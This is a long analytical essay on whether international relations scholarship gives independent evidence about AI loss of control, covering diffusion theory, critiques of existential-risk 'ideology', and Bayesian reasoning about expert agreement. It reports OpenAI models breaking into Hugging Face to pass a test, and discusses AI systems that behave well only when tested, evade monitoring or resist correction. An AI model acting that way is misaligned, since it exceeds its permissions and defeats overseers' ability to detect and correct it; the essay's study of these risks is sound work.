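Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied the diffusion argument directly to loss of control in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and people's adoption of those products as separate processes, and expect the last two to set the pace. They cite a survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

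Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system needs power as well as intelligence to do great harm, and that people decide how much power to give it. A company will not let AI make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A system that interpreted its instructions so literally that it would destroy the world to make paperclips would fail long before anyone gave it that much power. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

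They do not assume that developers will succeed in giving AI the right goals. They treat deception by models as an engineering problem and recommend other defences, including audits, monitoring, strict limits on access and automatic shut-offs. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few systems.

The argument from slow adoption to continued human control has four steps, which say different things about states and about misaligned systems.

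| Claim | What it implies for rival states | What it implies for misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Countries gain power from AI by using it widely | Inventing it first matters less | Little, since a system can do harm with access to a few important computers |
| Wide use takes decades | A country that is behind has time to catch up | People will hand over important decisions gradually |
| No sudden moment decides everything | Racing for a permanent lead makes little sense | A sudden takeover is unlikely, unless a system can take power that nobody gave it |
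| People have time to notice and correct failures | States can adjust their policies | Misalignment can be corrected, if people can see it and the system does not resist |

Diffusion theory gives good reasons to believe the claims about states, but it does not show that people will be able to detect misalignment or that a misaligned system will accept correction. A scholar can therefore agree with Ding and Horowitz about adoption and still fear misaligned AI.

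Slow adoption helps people find ordinary faults. Suppose a fault appears once in every 100,000 uses. A trial of 10,000 uses has about a 10% chance of revealing it, but a million uses will almost certainly do so. A company that adopts AI gradually can run the million uses on minor tasks before it trusts the system with major ones. But this calculation holds only if the system behaves the same way whatever is at stake. A misaligned system that could recognise tests and minor tasks might behave well in all of them. Overseers would then have to rely on the other defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and on the system not finding a way round them.

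Gradual adoption can also spread a shared flaw before anyone discovers it. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use software with a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault. If the products are unrelated, about ten hospitals will have a fault, and the others can take their patients. If all the products are built on the same AI model, there is a 1% chance that every hospital has the fault; otherwise none do. If the fault appears only after ten years, the hospitals may no longer have staff who know how to work without the software. Slow adoption would have given them more time to look for the fault, but they would also have grown more dependent on the model during that time.

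### Ding's work on safety cooperation

Ding himself does not use diffusion theory to dismiss the dangers of AI. In the EIG interview, he considered the objection that self-improving AI could suddenly give a country the equivalent of a hundred million programmers, able to launch cyberattacks. He still expected adoption to be slow and messy, because people would have to deploy and monitor the systems. But he compared everyone who makes such forecasts to monkeys throwing darts and said neither view was definitely right. He also worried that competition with China would distract the United States from managing accidents with powerful AI, a task that might require cooperation.

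Ding's 2024 article "Keep Your Enemies Safer" examined how countries have shared technology for keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure. The United States shared some of this knowledge with the Soviet Union but did not want to share some of the same technologies with China. Ding concluded that scientists on both sides need to know and trust one another first, because much of the knowledge they have to share is tacit. In a 2025 interview with Kevin Wang, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he recommended that American and Chinese scientists build those relationships now, so that they can work together on safety if "very transformative" AI appears.

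RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the same history to argue for more caution. It suggests that the United States might do better to discuss ways of managing risk and reporting incidents than technical subjects, because help with safety could also improve China's AI. Such talks might be enough to address the accident Ding described to Wang, in which a military drone malfunctions or is hacked and enters contested waters. Misalignment is harder to discuss this way, because researchers would probably need to share technical methods for detecting it.

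Most of Ding's safety research concerns accidents that don't involve an AI pursuing its own goals. In a paper on military software, he argued that developers often consult users too late to fix a confusing screen or menu. According to Schmidt Sciences, which funds his work, he has also studied why China has such a good safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power, a record he called puzzling.

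### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Business surveys fit diffusion theory fairly well. In mid-2025, the US Census Bureau found that about 9% of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services. Eurostat reported that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Adoption has been quick compared with the early decades of factory electrification, though a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for only one task.

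Individuals have adopted AI much faster. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. Ding could reply that economic growth depends on how organisations work, not on how many people use chatbots.

Neither set of figures is much evidence about self-improving AI, because only a few laboratories would have to adopt it. These laboratories have experts and large amounts of computing power, and they do not need to persuade cautious customers. The diffusion theorists have a strong case if AI spreads slowly even there, but if it spreads quickly, slow adoption elsewhere would offer little reassurance.

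AI agents already play a central part in engineering new AI systems, so adoption has not been slow there. But heavy use of AI need not make research much faster, because people still have to do the rest of the work. If AI makes half of a project ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by that much, the project goes more than five times as fast. Such bottlenecks support Mallaby's doubts about a sudden leap, but they could also make one hard to foresee, because a laboratory might see little acceleration until AI could do most of the remaining tasks.

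The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the idea that people decide how much power AI gets. One of the two models involved had not been released, so the harm did not depend on wide adoption. Nobody had given the models the power they gained, though it was far less than a takeover would require.

Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that the damage was limited and that OpenAI responded by planning changes to its training and monitoring, which is how they expect people to learn from failures. But Hugging Face did not know at first whose models had attacked it, and investigators would probably need much longer to trace an attack by a system that tried to hide what it had done.

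## Existential risk as ideology

Some scholars study the people who say AI could cause human extinction and leave aside whether they are right. This work belongs to critical security studies, which asks who declares something a threat, whom they claim to protect, and what the declaration permits. When a government calls migration a security threat, for example, scholars in this field ask which agencies gain money and powers and which migrants lose the protection of ordinary law.

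Some critics conclude that belief in existential risk from AI is an ideology, a set of beliefs that spreads because it suits powerful people. If they are right, governments may have a reason to ignore the warnings.

### Who speaks for humanity?

Nathan Sears wanted security policy to protect humanity as a whole. In 2023 Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry replied that such a policy could extend the power of a few states over everyone else. Corry is an international relations scholar at Leeds, but Hobson worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the criticism came partly from inside the field it criticized.

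Scholars who treat existential risk as ideology began with the word "humanity". Colonisers often excluded the people they called savages from it, and today the word can hide how unequally people cause disasters and suffer from them. A worldwide pause on AI, for instance, might protect everyone from an uncontrolled system but do the most harm in countries that hoped to use AI to make up for a shortage of doctors.

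Hobson and Corry also separated threats from risks. A threat is a direct danger, such as an army on the border, and a government can remove it. A risk is a set of conditions that might one day lead to harm. Such conditions exist almost everywhere and never quite disappear, so a government that treats them as emergencies can justify emergency measures indefinitely. Hobson and Corry's example was a 2019 paper in which Nick Bostrom supposed that a future invention might let a few individuals destroy civilisation. As a remedy, Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance, with everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones.

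Hobson and Corry's last objection was that states developed the practice of declaring emergencies to defend themselves, and it may not work the same way for the whole planet. Someone would have to decide what humanity needed and who was endangering it. The strongest states would probably make those decisions, and Hobson and Corry feared "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

The Baruch Plan of 1946 shows that the worry is reasonable, since the United States offered it on behalf of mankind and, according to Campbell Craig, would have run the resulting system. But Hobson and Corry did not show that any policy on existential risk had this effect so far, and they did not deny that catastrophic dangers exist. They called Sears's work helpful and asked what security policy should look like if such dangers multiply.

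### Three studies of how people talk about AI

*Apocalyptic imaginaries* (Baldus and Ferl 2026), an article in a security studies journal, examines how diplomats discuss military AI and nuclear weapons. It compares official documents from two international regimes, one of them the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

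An imaginary is a picture of the world and its future that a group shares and acts on. Baldus and Ferl found two in both sets of documents: that the weapons are unlike anything else a state owns, and that people can keep them under control. They concluded that these imaginaries increasingly lead governments to manage risks and stop the weapons from spreading, and to neglect disarmament and preventive bans. This could happen because a government that thinks a weapon is uniquely powerful will not want to give it up, and if it also thinks the weapon is controllable, it can justify keeping it.

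Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts (2026), in *Interrogating the imaginary turn*, explain that scholars usually study imaginaries by reading official texts closely and asking how a policy became possible, instead of testing what produced it. This method cannot show that an imaginary caused a policy. Nuclear-armed states, for example, might have preferred non-proliferation to disarmament no matter how people imagined the bomb, because non-proliferation lets them keep their own weapons.

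Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each appeared and which appeared together. They wanted to distinguish texts that describe an enemy and call for exceptional measures from texts that describe a risk and call for precautions.

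Government bodies differed sharply in emphasis. In a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 10.67% of the coded passages concerned militarisation and 3.34% concerned regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. Most of the scientific and technical organisations described a danger to humanity, whereas Leopold Aschenbrenner and Project 2025, a conservative policy programme, described one to the United States or the free world. The way authors present AI as a danger therefore varies, and seems to depend heavily on the institution they write for.

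The study covers only 25 texts, all from one country, so it cannot show how common each way of talking is. Mónica Ulloa Ruiz and Guillem Bas Graells, who wrote it, belong to the organisation that funded it, which works on global catastrophic risks. Ulloa Ruiz trained in anthropology and the social study of science, and Bas Graells in security and AI governance.

The third study comes from technology assessment, a field that evaluates the likely consequences of new technologies. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 for work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 items, and 81 remained after they removed duplicates, papers that only mentioned the subject and others that did not meet their criteria. At least two of the three authors read each remaining paper.

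Bareis and colleagues criticised many papers for defining dangerous AI by consciousness or self-awareness without explaining how a machine would acquire either. Others gave precise-looking probabilities for events that have never happened. Almost none discussed the chips, money, electricity and political support that AI development needs. The philosopher David Thorstad was an exception, arguing that limits on hardware would slow any runaway growth in machine intelligence. Bareis and colleagues concluded that the predicted futures were not plausible enough for policymakers to give them priority. They called these futures "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems that are more pleasant to think about than present ones.

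The criticisms of the papers are often fair, but the conclusion about the danger does not follow from them. Even 81 bad arguments for a claim would count against it only if nobody had better ones, and Bareis and colleagues cannot know that from their sample. They searched for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", so they could easily have missed technical papers on misalignment that never mention extinction. They also excluded books and unrefereed papers, although they cite an earlier review that found such work dominates the debate. They concede that their databases do not contain every scientific view, but use this to explain why they found so few critics of existential risk.

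The main argument for misalignment does not depend on AI being conscious, so their objection about consciousness misses it. They themselves quote Leonard Dung's account, in which a dangerous system would need superior skill at things like planning, persuasion and hacking. Researchers can test for those skills without settling whether the system is conscious.

### The charge at its strongest

Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, made the harshest case in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), calling speculation about AI "utterly frivolous but not harmless". Grba traced it to science fiction, religious longing and transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Grba wrote that most scholars of existential risk are white men from wealthy Western countries and that technology entrepreneurs pay for much of their work. Grba also cited a racist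 email that Bostrom sent as a student in 1996 and later apologised for, and the fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had promoted effective altruism, a movement closely linked to existential risk research.

Grba argues that the leading AI companies benefit from fear of AGI. They warn that it could be catastrophic, then suggest that only established companies with strong safeguards should be allowed to build it. These warnings make the companies look responsible and powerful and help keep competitors out. The companies also keep their most advanced work secret, so outsiders cannot test it properly.

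This case contains three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. The idea of existential risk from AI comes from a particular social group.
2. Talk of existential risk serves companies and states.
3. The idea is therefore false, or governments should discount it.

There is good evidence that the idea of existential risk from AI grew up among a small group of philosophers, programmers and donors, and even sympathetic insiders have complained about how alike they are. The idea has since spread beyond that group. In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned of threats to human survival. Its editors do not belong to a Californian subculture, though they may have learned of the idea from people who do.

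The second claim is true of some companies and states at some times. Zweibelson, writing for an American military audience, used existential danger to argue for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" that would let the free world win the AGI race and survive it. But the same fear can also hurt companies. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped to write. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to take safety precautions and made them liable for some catastrophic harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

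Bareis and colleagues overlook this conflict when they say that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, along with Vice President JD Vance, helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto lists existential risk among the ideas he regards as enemies, and Vance told the Paris summit in 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Denying the danger also serves companies by giving them an argument against regulation. If a belief is suspect whenever someone profits from it, then belief and disbelief in AI risk are both suspect, and this test cannot help anyone choose between them.

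### From origin to falsehood

The third claim does not follow from the other two. Rejecting an idea because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy.

The history of nuclear winter shows why it is a mistake to judge whether a risk is real by who proposed it or whose interests it serves. In 1983 Carl Sagan and four other scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and chill the Earth after a nuclear war. Sagan was a prominent opponent of President Reagan's arms build-up, and the Soviet government found the theory useful as propaganda. Neither fact affected how much smoke would rise or how long it would stay up. Scientists had to find that out with better climate models, and some early ones predicted milder cooling than Sagan's group had.

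To get from the first two claims to the third, a critic must also assume that people would issue these warnings whether or not the danger was real. Suppose someone who has not heard the warnings puts the chance of a serious danger at 10%. If AI executives are 90% likely to warn of a real danger and 30% likely to warn of an imaginary one, hearing them warn should raise the estimate to 25%. If they are 90% likely to warn in either case, because warnings attract investors, the estimate should stay at 10%.

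A critic who shows that AI executives' warnings are marketing gives people a reason to ignore them as testimony. The warnings would be evidence against the danger only if executives were more likely to give them when there was no danger than when there was. The critic would also still have to answer the executives' arguments, because the truth of a premise about how training works doesn't depend on who states it.

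Grba does offer two arguments about the content of the idea. One is that nobody has an adequate definition of intelligence or any precedent for superintelligence, so predictions about it cannot be a legitimate basis for policy. This is a good reason to distrust exact probabilities, but equally a reason to distrust confident assurances that nothing will go wrong. Governments also often have to make policy about unprecedented events, as they did with war between nuclear powers.

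Grba also argues against Bostrom that there is no reason to think software built to pursue a set goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom's argument from instrumental convergence treats power as a means, not an ultimate purpose. In the same way, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to pass a test.

### Is it enough to study the effects?

Most critical scholars can reply that they never denied the danger. They study the effects of warnings, and a true warning can still do harm. The attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, were real, and governments used them to justify torture. The study by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells does not depend on whether AI turns out to be dangerous.

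Elke Schwarz, a political theorist who writes about war, takes this approach in *Myth, Power, and Agency*, a collection of essays by Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025). Schwarz compares the heads of technology companies to prophets, because claiming to know how the world will end also gives them a say in how to save it, including what armies should buy. Such prophecies can stall political debate, Schwarz adds, because ordinary disagreements seem petty beside the end of the world. Even someone who shares these executives' fears may find it useful to read Schwarz's observation that they help to decide what AI becomes while describing it as a force beyond anyone's control.

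Claims about the effects of existential risk framing also need evidence, and the evidence is mixed. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat*, a commentary on the 2023 extinction statement, objects that comparing AI to nuclear war encourages the all-or-nothing thinking behind the most dangerous parts of the arms race. Tech Policy Press's *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* points out that fear of nuclear catastrophe also built public support for arms control.

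Bareis and colleagues worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased policing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 with survey experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic AI made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Legislators and research funders might still behave differently, since they have limited time and money to divide.

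Critics also disagree about which effects are bad. Baldus and Ferl regret that governments manage risks instead of discussing bans. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend risk management because it avoids the secrecy and emergency powers that come with talk of enemies. Hobson and Corry fear that a politics of risk would be harder to contain than a politics of threats. This dispute is difficult to settle without asking how dangerous the technology is, since a ban would be an overreaction to a minor risk, but better record-keeping would not be enough if there is a serious chance of extinction.

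A study of effects can greatly improve a policy decision, but it does not show how large the risk is. Suppose a licensing law would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would do 1,000 units of harm, but would also concentrate power in a few companies, which would do 10 units of harm. The law is worth having if the risk is above 2%. If critics then show that the concentration of power would do 50 units of harm, the law is worth having only if the risk is above 10%, and a government still has to know whether it is.

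Studying effects is enough to choose between two policies when both would reduce the danger equally and one is easier to abuse. For instance, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that governments don't have to declare an emergency before making AI developers report how they trained and tested a model.

Some authors who set out to study effects end up judging the danger as well. In the same collection as Schwarz, Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, writes that the true horrors of battlefield AI will come less from misaligned machines than from the passions of the people who use them. Lindsay argues well that human judgement will continue to matter in war, but does not examine how likely misalignment is, which the comparison requires. Bareis and colleagues do something similar when they say that these futures can be neither proved nor disproved and then advise policymakers not to prioritise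 them.

The scholars closest to international relations mostly discuss only the effects of claims about existential risk. The firmest statements that the danger is implausible or doesn't merit a policy response come from work in technology assessment and the arts.

### Resignations and secrecy in 2026

Two people who left AI companies made criticisms that seem unlikely to have helped sell a product. This counts against the view that warnings are only marketing, since such warnings should come mainly from people who profit from them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote in October.

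These departures weaken the premise that people would issue the warnings whether or not the danger was real, because most people would not give up a well-paid job to advertise their former employer. They do not refute the claim about social origin, because Coxon and Robinson worked in the companies where the idea is most popular, and people can sincerely share a mistake with their colleagues. Former staff may also keep their shares and gain an audience.

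The companies' treatment of outsiders fits Grba's account better, though not perfectly. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, a charge they dispute. The Associated Press reported that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It had also given two outside researchers, one of them from METR, three weeks of close access to the system that monitors its AI agents, and METR published the weaknesses they found.

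METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low as of July 2026. It tentatively agreed, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So a company can warn of danger in general while withholding evidence about its own systems, much as Grba says. In this case, though, the withheld evidence made an outside evaluator more worried about the company's safeguards. One would expect the opposite if the danger were a story companies tell to look powerful. Critics who suspect the warnings are marketing would learn more from outside tests of unreleased models than from another study of what executives say.

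## Is agreement from international relations scholars independent evidence?

Most international relations scholars have no AI models to sell, so their warnings are hard to dismiss as advertising. But they may still be repeating what others have told them. Suppose a reader has already raised their estimate of the danger because many AI researchers fear misaligned AI. How much further should the estimate rise if an international relations scholar agrees?

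A scholar's agreement that there is a risk of losing control of AI is independent evidence if the scholar would probably have said something different if there were no such risk, even after hearing what others had said. A scholar who accepts whatever AI researchers conclude would have agreed with them either way, so that agreement is not independent evidence.

### Followers who add nothing

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagined a guru whose followers believe everything the guru believes. Someone who knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from hearing that a thousand followers share it, even though each follower is right as often as the guru.

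Goldman proved the point with Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The weight of an expert's agreement depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the expert would agree if the claim were true divided by the chance if it were false. A reader converts the starting probability into odds and multiplies them by this ratio to get the revised odds.

Suppose a reader gives the claim a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9. An AI researcher would endorse it 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. That is a likelihood ratio of 3, so the researcher's agreement raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%.

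For a second expert, the ratio has to take account of the first. If X is the first expert, Y the second and H the claim, it is

P(Y agrees | X agrees and H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X agrees and H is false).

If Y is as reliable as X and judges independently, the ratio is also 3, and the estimate rises to 50%. If Y always copies X, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 25%. Goldman pointed out that this can happen even if Y doesn't copy X perfectly. For example, if Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, Y's agreement still adds no evidence.

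Real scholars probably fall in between. Suppose Y copies X half the time and otherwise judges independently. If the claim is true, Y agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%. If it is false, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%, so Y's agreement is only 1.33 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false.

| Second expert | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after both agree |
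|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 60% | 20% | 3 | 50% |
| Copies half the time | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 31% |
| Goes along 80% of the time regardless | 80% | 80% | 1 | 25% |
| Always copies | 100% | 100% | 1 | 25% |

Copying half the time therefore cuts the second expert's effect by about three-quarters, from 25 percentage points to 6. The same problem arises among AI researchers. Goldman observed that people in one field are often influenced by the same third person, so a reader should not count every signature on the 2023 extinction statement as independent evidence.

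### How a borrowed view can still count

Goldman described two ways in which a second expert can add something. One is to have separate evidence, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. The other is to listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections the first expert never considered, and find that those objections fail. International relations scholars could use the second method even if they have no evidence of their own about AI. Suppose a scholar would accept every true claim from AI researchers but reject half of the false ones. The scholar would then be twice as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one, and this ratio of 2 raises the estimate from 25% to 40%.

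Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, went further and rejected the principle that a completely dependent opinion adds nothing. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains the dispute with an example in which Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad checks the answer first, his agreement seems to provide some evidence. It also seems to do so if he only checks that Beth is good at logic, because then we have learned something about her.

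Barnett defends the principle by proposing a test of dependence: whether someone who knew how Chad works and what Beth answered could have predicted that Chad would agree. Chad's agreement is informative if he might have corrected a mistake, but not if he always checks and never changes anything. If we already knew that he trusted Beth, his copying her answer gives us no new information.

Rendall and colleagues did some of this vetting of sources. They wrote that the warnings about extinction deserve to be taken seriously because many leading experts, "many independent of industry", signed the 2023 statement. International relations scholars may be good at judging whether a source is credible, since they have long studied officials and companies that exaggerate threats. But a reader who had already noticed the academics among the signatories would learn little from Rendall and colleagues'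 assessment.

Two people who rely on the same source can both provide evidence. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate by Alves and Posselt, gives the example of two experts who separately read a new book and accept its conclusion. A novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the conclusion than a novice who hears from one, because each expert used their own knowledge to judge the book. But that book is about the experts' own subject. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is mostly about how machines might acquire and pursue goals, so a specialist in deterrence who finds it convincing is judging that question as a well-read member of the public would.

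Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied to Goldman that the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption, and defended, with qualifications, siding with the larger number of experts. Coady still found some truth in Goldman's principle, which information cascades, a concept from economics, illustrate. In a cascade, people sensibly ignore their own evidence because earlier choices seem to outweigh it. Suppose people choose in turn between two restaurants, and each has heard one equally reliable tip. The first two follow their own tips and choose the same restaurant. A third person whose tip favours the other restaurant has one tip against two, so joins them. Everyone who comes later reasons the same way, so a queue of a hundred people reflects only two tips.

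A cascade could form among scholars too. If a few respected theorists said that misaligned AI was a serious danger, colleagues with private doubts might reasonably defer to them, and the discipline would look more certain than its evidence justified.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, gives the best reason for consulting other disciplines, which is that experts with different training are more likely to notice one another's mistakes. A government judging how a policy will affect unemployment, for instance, would do better to ask a macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a sociologist than to ask three macroeconomists from the same central bank.

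Wright also found a flaw in a supposed proof that agreement is more reliable when experts think for themselves. The proof assumed that when experts influence one another, all the extra agreement this produces is on false claims. But influence can also spread good arguments. The case for a mixed group therefore depends on whether its members have skills that would expose a particular error. Whether international relations scholars have such skills varies from one part of the argument about AI to another.

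### Which parts can the discipline judge?

The argument that an AI race will end in disaster makes four claims.

1. Developers will build capable AI systems that pursue unintended goals and resist correction.
2. States and firms will race to build them.
3. They will fail to agree on limits in time.
4. The result will be a catastrophe.

International relations scholars have almost no evidence of their own on the first claim. Weisiger wrote that a scholar of international security is "not equipped to speak with confidence" about how likely AGI is to arrive soon. Such a scholar is no better equipped to judge what goals AGI would have.

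One possible exception is neorealism, which holds that states seek power or security whatever else they want, because those that neglect it may not survive. Rendall and colleagues point out that this resembles the argument that an advanced AI would seek power whatever its goals. If the history of states supported neorealism, it would be evidence, collected long before current concerns about AI, that actors with different aims can converge on the same means.

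Agreement from neorealists would be fairly weak evidence. People run states, and they may seek power for reasons other than logic, such as pride. Many scholars, including constructivists, also reject neorealism. Even if neorealists are right about states, their theory doesn't cover whether training will give an AI system goals its makers did not intend.

The discipline has much more to offer on the second claim. Its scholars have studied arms races for decades, including cases in which governments raced because they misjudged their rivals. According to AI Frontiers, Americans feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", both of them imaginary. This evidence makes an AI race more plausible, since governments have raced without good reason before, but it also gives grounds for doubting claims that China is already racing. Rendall and colleagues draw on the political scientist Jack Snyder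 to compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups that stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats.

On the third claim, scholars can compare AI with weapons that governments have tried to control. In RAND's collection, Vaynman and Volpe doubt treaties because of the problems of inspection, which would exist even if every AI system were perfectly obedient. Their pessimism is therefore largely independent of AI researchers' warnings about misalignment.

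The fourth claim falls partly within the discipline's expertise. Weisiger notes that the United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Russia has had strong reasons to use its best cyberweapons against Ukraine, yet it has not disabled Ukrainian society. These cases suggest that an AI would find it hard to conquer and rule people. They are less reassuring about an AI that did not need anyone's obedience. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison of AI to an engineer who floods an anthill to build a dam, without malice toward the ants.

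Suppose a reader gives the four claims probabilities of 50%, 80%, 50% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then 10%. If scholars proved that the middle two, a race and a failure to agree, were certain, that chance would rise to 25%. If they showed instead that the chance of a race was only 20%, the chance of all four would fall to 2.5%.

However well we understand how states behave, then, this route to catastrophe is likely only if the first and last claims are likely too. The figures leave out some possibilities, such as that a single careless company could lose control of an AI system without any race, or that a race might make misalignment more likely. Even so, a scholar who says "AI is an existential risk" may be an authority on only two of the four claims, so it is useful for readers to find out which ones the scholar has examined.

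### What the notes reveal

The article by Rendall and colleagues is the fullest treatment of misalignment by an international relations scholar. Its notes show that the section on alignment relies mainly on AI researchers and philosophers, including Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Steve Omohundro, Joseph Carlsmith, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The section also cites reports on the incidents of 2026 and a survey of AI researchers.

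That section cites international relations scholars for other purposes. Rendall and colleagues cite Ayoub and Payne on the incentive to strike first, Rendall's own work on complacency about nuclear weapons, and Fearon to disagree with him. None of these citations is evidence that an AI system would be misaligned. The sections on war and on whether China is racing draw much more on the discipline, including Dale Copeland's history of major wars and Fearon's 1995 article on bargaining. Even the claim that racing makes developers careless rests mostly on work by writers on AI risk.

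Rendall's co-authors, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already published on the dangers of AI, and the new article's alignment section cites four of their earlier works. Anyone who had read those works could have predicted what they would say about misalignment, so by Barnett's test their agreement adds very little evidence. Rendall's agreement may add more, but the article does not show which of its arguments he checked or what would have changed his mind.

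To its credit, the article does not exaggerate what its sources establish. In one of them, a 2023 review, Rose Hadshar concluded that nobody could be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large existential risk or that it is no risk at all.

Fearon's chapter for RAND, by contrast, drew its main argument from Thomas Schelling, Edward Geist's study of nuclear warfare and Fearon's own earlier work. He cited Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors as people who compare AGI with the nuclear revolution, a comparison he rejected. He defined AGI broadly enough to cover everything from today's language models to superintelligence, and said his arguments did not depend critically on when it arrived. His conclusion about nuclear deterrence would therefore hold even if AI researchers' forecasts were wrong. But he had no considered view on AI as an independent actor,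 so his chapter is not evidence for or against the risk of misalignment.

Gunitsky took the theory of deterrence from international relations, but one of the main examples, the break-in at Hugging Face, became known because the companies involved disclosed it. A political scientist can check whether the theory fits the events as disclosed, but cannot easily verify the companies' account.

Funding may influence which questions scholars study. RAND's initiative on AGI discloses gifts made or recommended by donors including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn. Several of these donors also support work on AI risk, but RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.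 No such clear link between funding and conclusions is visible in international relations scholarship on AI risk. Fearon, for example, wrote for a project with these donors and concluded that governments had little reason to panic about a rival's AGI.

A bias shared by a whole field would be harder to detect. Goldman warned that researchers who compete for grants may habitually exaggerate how strong their evidence is. AI Frontiers complains that funders have spent millions of dollars on studies of AI and nuclear war, and that dramatic fears have crowded out more realistic ones. But the funders it lists include the US Department of Defense, the MacArthur Foundation, Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute, and it is hard to think of one conclusion that would suit them all.

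### Silence and dissent

Most international relations scholars have written nothing about misalignment. Should a reader take this as evidence that they find the idea unconvincing?

One scholar's silence is almost no evidence about whether the danger is real. Suppose a scholar has a 2% chance of publishing a warning if the danger is real and a 1% chance if it isn't. The chance of silence is then 98% if the danger is real and 99% if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 98 to 99. But if a hundred such scholars each decided independently to say nothing, a reader who began with a 25% credence that the danger is real should drop to about 11%.

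But scholars in one discipline do not decide independently what to write about. They learn to treat technology as a tool of states, and they submit their work to journals whose referees want cases. If these influences would have kept all hundred of them quiet whether or not the danger was real, their silence is no evidence against it. Silence after the incidents of 2026 might be better evidence, because those incidents gave them some cases to discuss.

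Open disagreement is more informative. In the earlier example, half the time the second expert simply copied the first. If the second expert disagrees, that judgement must be independent, because a copier would have agreed. The disagreement therefore lowers the estimate from 25% to about 14%, just as it would if the expert never copied. By the same reasoning, when a scholar who usually defers to AI researchers rejects one of their claims, that rejection deserves particular attention.

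Sceptics can copy one another too, or make the same mistake without ever meeting. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time. If they all apply the method perfectly, they always agree, and their shared judgement is no stronger evidence than one person's. One observer who uses a different, equally accurate method provides as much evidence as all of them together.

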